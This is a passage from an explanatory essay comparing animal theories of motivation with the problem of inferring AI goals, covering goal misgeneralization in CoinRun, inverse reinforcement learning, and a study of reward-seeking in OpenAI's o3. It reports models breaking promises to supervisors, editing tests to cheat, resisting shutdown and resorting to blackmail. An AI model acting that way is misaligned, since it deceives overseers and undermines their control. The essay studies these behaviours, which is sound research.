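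Murayama and Jach distinguish explaining behaviour by a need for competence from the circular reasoning that Brown criticised. A need for competence can predict behaviour that nobody had in mind when proposing it, so it may be more than a new name for solving puzzles. Brown had made a related point by joking that a psychologist could define the strength of a man's drive as the length of his nose. The psychologist could measure it precisely, but the definition would be useless unless men with long noses behaved as if they were more motivated. Murayama and Jach add that even a measure that predicts behaviour well may not show what produces it.

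The vagueness also causes practical problems. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether satisfying students' need for competence improves their mathematics marks. Whether to hold self-esteem constant depends on whether it is part of that need, which the definition leaves open. Students with more self-esteem may also get better marks, which is a reason to hold it constant, but if it is part of the need, doing so would remove some of the effect the researcher is trying to measure.

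Murayama and Jach propose replacing the single motive with the steps that produce the behaviour. They use models of information-seeking as an example:

1. The agent notices a gap in its knowledge.
2. It estimates how rewarding the missing information would be, and looks for it if the estimate is high enough.
3. Finding the information is rewarding, so the agent comes to value similar information more.
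4. What it has learned reveals further gaps, and the process starts again.

An agent built like this keeps exploring as if it wanted mastery, although no part of it represents a need for mastery. Researchers have put some of these models into robots.

The same approach could make functional autonomy more precise. Suppose a sailor values a voyage at 10 because of the wage, and after each voyage his estimate moves a fifth of the way towards what he got from it. Then the wage stops. The table compares a sailor who gets nothing else from sailing with one who still gets 4 from each voyage.

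| Unpaid voyages | Estimate if sailing gives him nothing | Estimate if sailing gives him 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 4.1 |

After two voyages, both men still value sailing highly, and an observer could easily mistake the first for a lover of the sea. After 20 voyages, they value it quite differently. But the model doesn't explain where the 4 comes from, and calling it a love of sailing would create another black box. The value *u* in the stopping rule has the same weakness. Murayama and Jach warn that anyone can make a formula fit by adding a bonus for whatever behaviour needs explaining.

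Their own model also assumes a motive, since its agent seeks rewarding information. They accept this, but think the assumption is narrower and easier to investigate. They also accept that explanations at different levels can be correct for different purposes, and a defender of Allport can reasonably build on that. People knew that hunger makes animals work for food long before they knew how it does so. Similarly, we can find out whether a man still sails for his wage without knowing what happens in his brain.

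The critique is strongest against motives that are supposed to explain a very wide range of behaviour, and Murayama and Jach say that the problem is a matter of degree. The puzzle experiment gives some support to the idea that monkeys like to work latches, but much less to the idea that a need for competence explains both the monkeys' behaviour and why students revise for exams.

### What each explanation predicts

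In the table, a drive means a drive for the act itself. Under an instrumental explanation, the agent acts to get some outcome. The last column shows what happens when the agent gets that outcome without having to act.

| Explanation | Learns something new to get access | Pays a cost in advance | Goes back after an interruption | Finds another route | Continues in unfamiliar settings | Gets the outcome without acting |
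|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, to the same act | Yes | Carries on |
| Habit | No | No | Only if the cue is there | No | No | Carries on if the cue is there |
| Anticipatory cue | Yes, while the cue arouses hope or fear | Yes, while the cue arouses hope or fear | Only if the cue is there | Yes, to the reward or to safety | No | Usually stops |
| Unregistered change | Yes, until it learns of the change | Yes, until it learns of the change | Yes, until it learns of the change | Yes, to the old outcome | Yes, if it expects the act to work there | Stops |
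| Misidentified motive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, even one that leaves out the act | Yes, if the act still serves the real goal | Stops if this is the real goal |

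## What can persistence tell us about the goals of an AI system?

Extinction happens because an animal learns from acts that go unrewarded. Most AI systems don't learn this way once they are in use. A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, numbers that a training program adjusts. In reinforcement learning, the program adjusts them to make rewarded acts more likely. Developers usually leave the parameters fixed after training, so the network keeps responding to a given input as it did when training ended, whether or not a reward follows.

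Going unrewarded does not change a model whose parameters are fixed, so we should expect its behaviour to persist whatever its goals are, and even if it has none. If persistence is certain both with and without a drive, observing it leaves a prior probability of 0.2 for a drive at 0.2.

A model with fixed parameters can still respond to new information in its input. For example, a chatbot that reads a message saying a test is broken may stop trying to pass it. Some developers also keep training their systems after release. If the reward stops while training continues, the behaviour it rewarded should usually weaken, because common training methods compare the reward an agent gets with the reward it expected.

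It is also unclear whether reward becomes an agent's goal. Training strengthens whatever in the network led to the rewarded act, and that need not include any representation of reward. The AI researcher Alex Turner has argued that such agents generally won't be trying to get reward. The LessWrong forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagrees and thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Seeing a trained model continue its behaviour without reward can't settle this, since both sides would expect it to continue.

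### An agent that ran past the coin

An agent can also keep doing something after its reward has moved elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives an early demonstration, using an agent trained to play a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent earned 10 points for reaching it and none for anything else. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

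At least three goals would have earned the agent full reward in training: getting the coin, moving right and reaching the end wall. An agent pursuing any of them would have run to the same spot, so all three would have been rewarded equally. Langosco and colleagues expect agents in this position to learn whichever goal is easiest to learn. If they are right, the agent may never have been after the coin, so we can't conclude from its continued running that a way of getting the coin had become an end in itself.

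To test whether the agent's goal was to move right or to reach the wall, the researchers let it pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time, which rules out the wall as its goal. But the system also included a critic, which predicts future reward and guides learning during training. The critic's predictions were highest just before the wall, and seeing the coin had no discernible effect on them. The component that chose the moves had therefore learned something different from the critic, so the agent may not have had a single goal.

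The agent did much better when the coin's position varied in training, even if it varied in only 2% of the levels. At 2%, an agent that only ran right would have lost little reward. If it missed half of the randomly placed coins, it would have missed one coin in 100 overall and averaged roughly 9.9 points a level instead of 10. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to pursue coins anywhere. A little variety isn't always enough, though. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, a mouse that had learned to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze kept relying on the location until the cheese could appear in quite a large area.

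Later work shows that success rates can also mislead. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so its success rate does not show that it was usually pursuing the coin. The same paper describes an agent that kept learning in the new levels without any information about reward. It went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. An agent's apparent goal can therefore change even when it receives no information that its reward has changed.

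### Collecting keys that open nothing

Another of Langosco and colleagues' games looks more like a case of functional autonomy. The agent had to collect keys to open chests, but earned a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it already had.

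The agent found keys in mazes it had not seen before, so it wasn't simply repeating a sequence of moves. It also pursued the pictures, which suggests that it was responding to how a key looks, regardless of what the key was for. But nothing in training had taught it that a key could be useless, and it may never have collected keys in order to open chests. The researchers could check this by testing copies of the agent saved at different points in training. If the early copies stopped collecting once they had enough keys and the later ones didn't, that would show that collecting keys began as a means of opening chests and later became independent of that goal.

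Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to tell an agent with the wrong goal from one that has broken down. They compare the probability of the agent's path if it were pursuing some goal with the probability of the same path under a rule that pursues nothing. In a small grid world, the method gave a 99.99% probability that a path to the goal's former location was goal-directed, and about 7% for a path that got stuck. The method needs a list of possible goals, with a probability for each, and becomes impractical in large environments.

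### Why the same behaviour fits different goals

Suppose we want to know whether the CoinRun agent is pursuing the coin or the right-hand end of the level. The table shows how much reward it would get for each goal if reaching either were worth 10 and the game ended when the agent touched the coin.

| What the agent does | If it is after the coin | If it is after the right-hand end |
|---|---|---|
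| Runs right in a training level | 10 | 10 |
| Runs past the coin in a new level | 0 | 10 |
| Stops for the coin in a new level | 10 | 0 |

No amount of watching the agent in the training levels can show whether it is after the coin or the wall, because the coin is always by the wall there. A new level with the coin somewhere else helps only if we assume that the agent recognises the coin and acts to get what it is after. An agent that wanted the coin but expected to find it by the wall would also run past it.

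Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out a reward from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the full set of reward functions for which a given way of behaving is optimal. The set always includes useless ones, such as a constant reward. Martin notes in *Lecture6 IRL* that if every state is equally rewarding, all behaviour is equally good, so a constant reward fits any behaviour. Multiplying all the rewards by five also leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

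Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour is even harder when we don't know how rational the agent is. They describe an agent by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Three of their explanations fit every possible agent, and two of these correspond closely to explanations of animal behaviour.

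| Planner | Reward function | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Does the same thing whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | A habit |
| Picks the act with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent in fact does, 0 for anything else | A drive for the act itself |
| Picks the act with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the agent in fact does, 0 for anything else | An agent that always does what it likes least |

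The second row is the inference from persistence to a drive in mathematical form, and no behaviour could ever count against it.

It is natural to reply that we should choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. By this standard, all three rows are about as simple as an explanation can be, because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic account of someone's wants and biases is longer. We can also take any realistic account and reverse both the planner and the rewards, which gives opposite goals at almost no extra length. (The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, and nobody has a settled definition of one.)

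They concluded that observers need assumptions that behaviour alone can't supply. We reject the third row because we assume that agents are mostly competent at getting what they want. That assumption is reasonable for an agent that dodges every enemy, but such an agent can still fail to recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Langosco and colleagues could separate the two goals by moving the coin. It is harder to separate what a language model's developers intend from what its grader rewards. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that tries to score well behaves just like one that does what they intend.

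Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on those beliefs. In an example from their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a user asked a model for a random odd number. Stray data in the request suggested that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

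Their method has four steps:

1. They generate thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos. These describe a grader that prefers one thing and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, that prefers the opposite.
2. They train a copy of the model on these documents, so that it comes to treat the claims as true.
3. They train a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
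4. They give both copies the same tasks and measure how far the behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference.

The documents need to describe a grader whose preferences conflict with someone else's. If they only described a grader that likes a certain style of code, a model might adopt the style because it inferred that users liked it too. The documents also never describe how AI models behave, because a model could imitate that behaviour. The researchers avoided stating the grader's preferences in the task because a model might not believe them, or might recognise a test and do what it thought the testers wanted.

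They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. When the choice was harmless, such as between single and double quotation marks in code, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training. This suggests that the models had become more responsive to the grader in particular.

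In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, but it could then finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with each figure based on about 300 attempts. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader wanted.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
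|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents as it did when they described a grader that rewards finishing the task. It broke the promise less often when it believed the grader rewards honesty. Its honesty therefore depended on what it thought the grader rewarded, though someone who saw only the 9% result might think the model valued keeping its word. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result.

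Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose aims they knew more about. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models in a way that led them to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On one coding choice, one of these models shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for its original. The researchers also trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks the method identified the right party each time, but on three other sets of tasks the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

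The evidence for an increase during training comes from a single run, and mostly from short programming tasks. Models sometimes failed to recall what they had learned from the documents. The researchers also had to adjust the method extensively before it worked reliably, so if they found nothing in a new model, it would be hard to say why. Training on the documents could have changed the models in other ways. Later versions might simply have learned the documents better, although the researchers found that this didn't adequately explain the increase.

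The method doesn't show whether pleasing the grader is an end in itself. A model might please the grader to avoid modification or to gain influence later, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count these cases as reward-seeking too. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to a desire for reward are at least about as plausible. To tell these motives apart, researchers would have to change other beliefs, for example by convincing a model that its score could no longer affect what happened to it. A model that wanted a high score for its own sake should still try to get one.

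### Carrying on after a shutdown request

In 2025, researchers disagreed about why some models kept working on a task despite being asked to shut down. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, concluded that some models will interfere with a shutdown to finish a task, even when explicitly told not to. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes the behaviour to conflicting instructions with no clear priority. DeepMind's researchers thought the behaviour gave little evidence of a survival drive but did not rule one out.

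Both explanations refer to the unfinished task, so neither requires the model to value its own survival. If a model stays on only to finish a task, it should have no reason to stay on once the task is done. The behaviour can still be harmful, because staying on is useful for almost any task.

### Reading too much into what a model does

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, warned against drawing strong conclusions from this kind of behaviour. They were reviewing research on scheming, in which an AI system would covertly and strategically pursue goals its developers didn't intend. They compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Nim produced a string of 16 signs, mostly requests for an orange. The psychologist Herbert Terrace analysed recordings of Nim and found that the trainers had been unknowingly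 prompting the signs. Nim may also have learned that if he kept signing, he would eventually get what he wanted.

Summerfield and colleagues thought that many studies of scheming relied on anecdotes, lacked proper controls and described models in language that the results didn't justify. They also suspected that the results often seemed alarming because of the scenario used in the test. Nobody worries if a model wavers when it has instructions to recommend one dessert but also learns that another is better. A model that wavers between finishing a task and shutting down may be doing the same thing, but the scenario makes it sound like a fight for survival.

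Some of the researchers whose work Summerfield and colleagues discussed objected. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes Sören Mindermann, Armstrong's co-author on inferring preferences, who had also worked on a study in which models resorted to blackmail. He said the criticisms "don't apply across the board", which Summerfield and colleagues had acknowledged. Aengus Lynch, the lead author of the blackmail study, said the team had set out to create a shocking demonstration of what models could do. That is a good reason to run such a study, but its results can't show how often models would do the same in ordinary use. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts many of the limitations and still concludes that the research points to concerning behaviour.

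Højmark and colleagues' study avoids some of these problems because it compares opposite conditions and reports how often each behaviour occurred. It also doesn't have to assume that a model's account of its own reasoning is accurate.

### Where the comparison with animals fails

A language model does nothing until it receives an input, whereas a rat gets hungry without being prompted. There is therefore no obvious way to look in a model for the general restlessness that Brown treated as a sign of drive. An experimenter can feed a rat without changing what the lever does, but the text given to a language model often prompts the act, sets the goal and describes the situation, so a small change in wording can alter all three at once.

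We can usually assume that a rat is the same animal from one test to the next. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a language model can play many different roles, and compare it to an actor who is convincing as a gangster. Its behaviour in one role may be a poor guide to its behaviour in another, which complicates the tests for a drive. If a rat stops pressing a lever in an unfamiliar box, habit is a reasonable explanation, but a model that stops in an unfamiliar setting may simply have taken on a different role. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as something a model shows on a particular range of tasks, and don't assume it will appear on others.

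McDougall could explain a phobia as a new trigger for an old instinct, but the CoinRun agent had no instincts for its running to depend on. Language models, unlike the CoinRun agent, learn from a vast amount of human writing, including stories about people who lie, seek power and fear death. A model can therefore write convincingly about wanting to survive without having learned to want it, so what it writes about its motives is weak evidence of them.

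In other ways, AI systems are easier to study than animals. Kalish had to use different rats for each amount of fear training and assume that the groups were otherwise alike. Researchers can copy a model exactly, teach the copies opposite things, and test each one in the same situation hundreds of times. They can also go back to a version saved before a behaviour appeared, which they can't do with an animal or a person.
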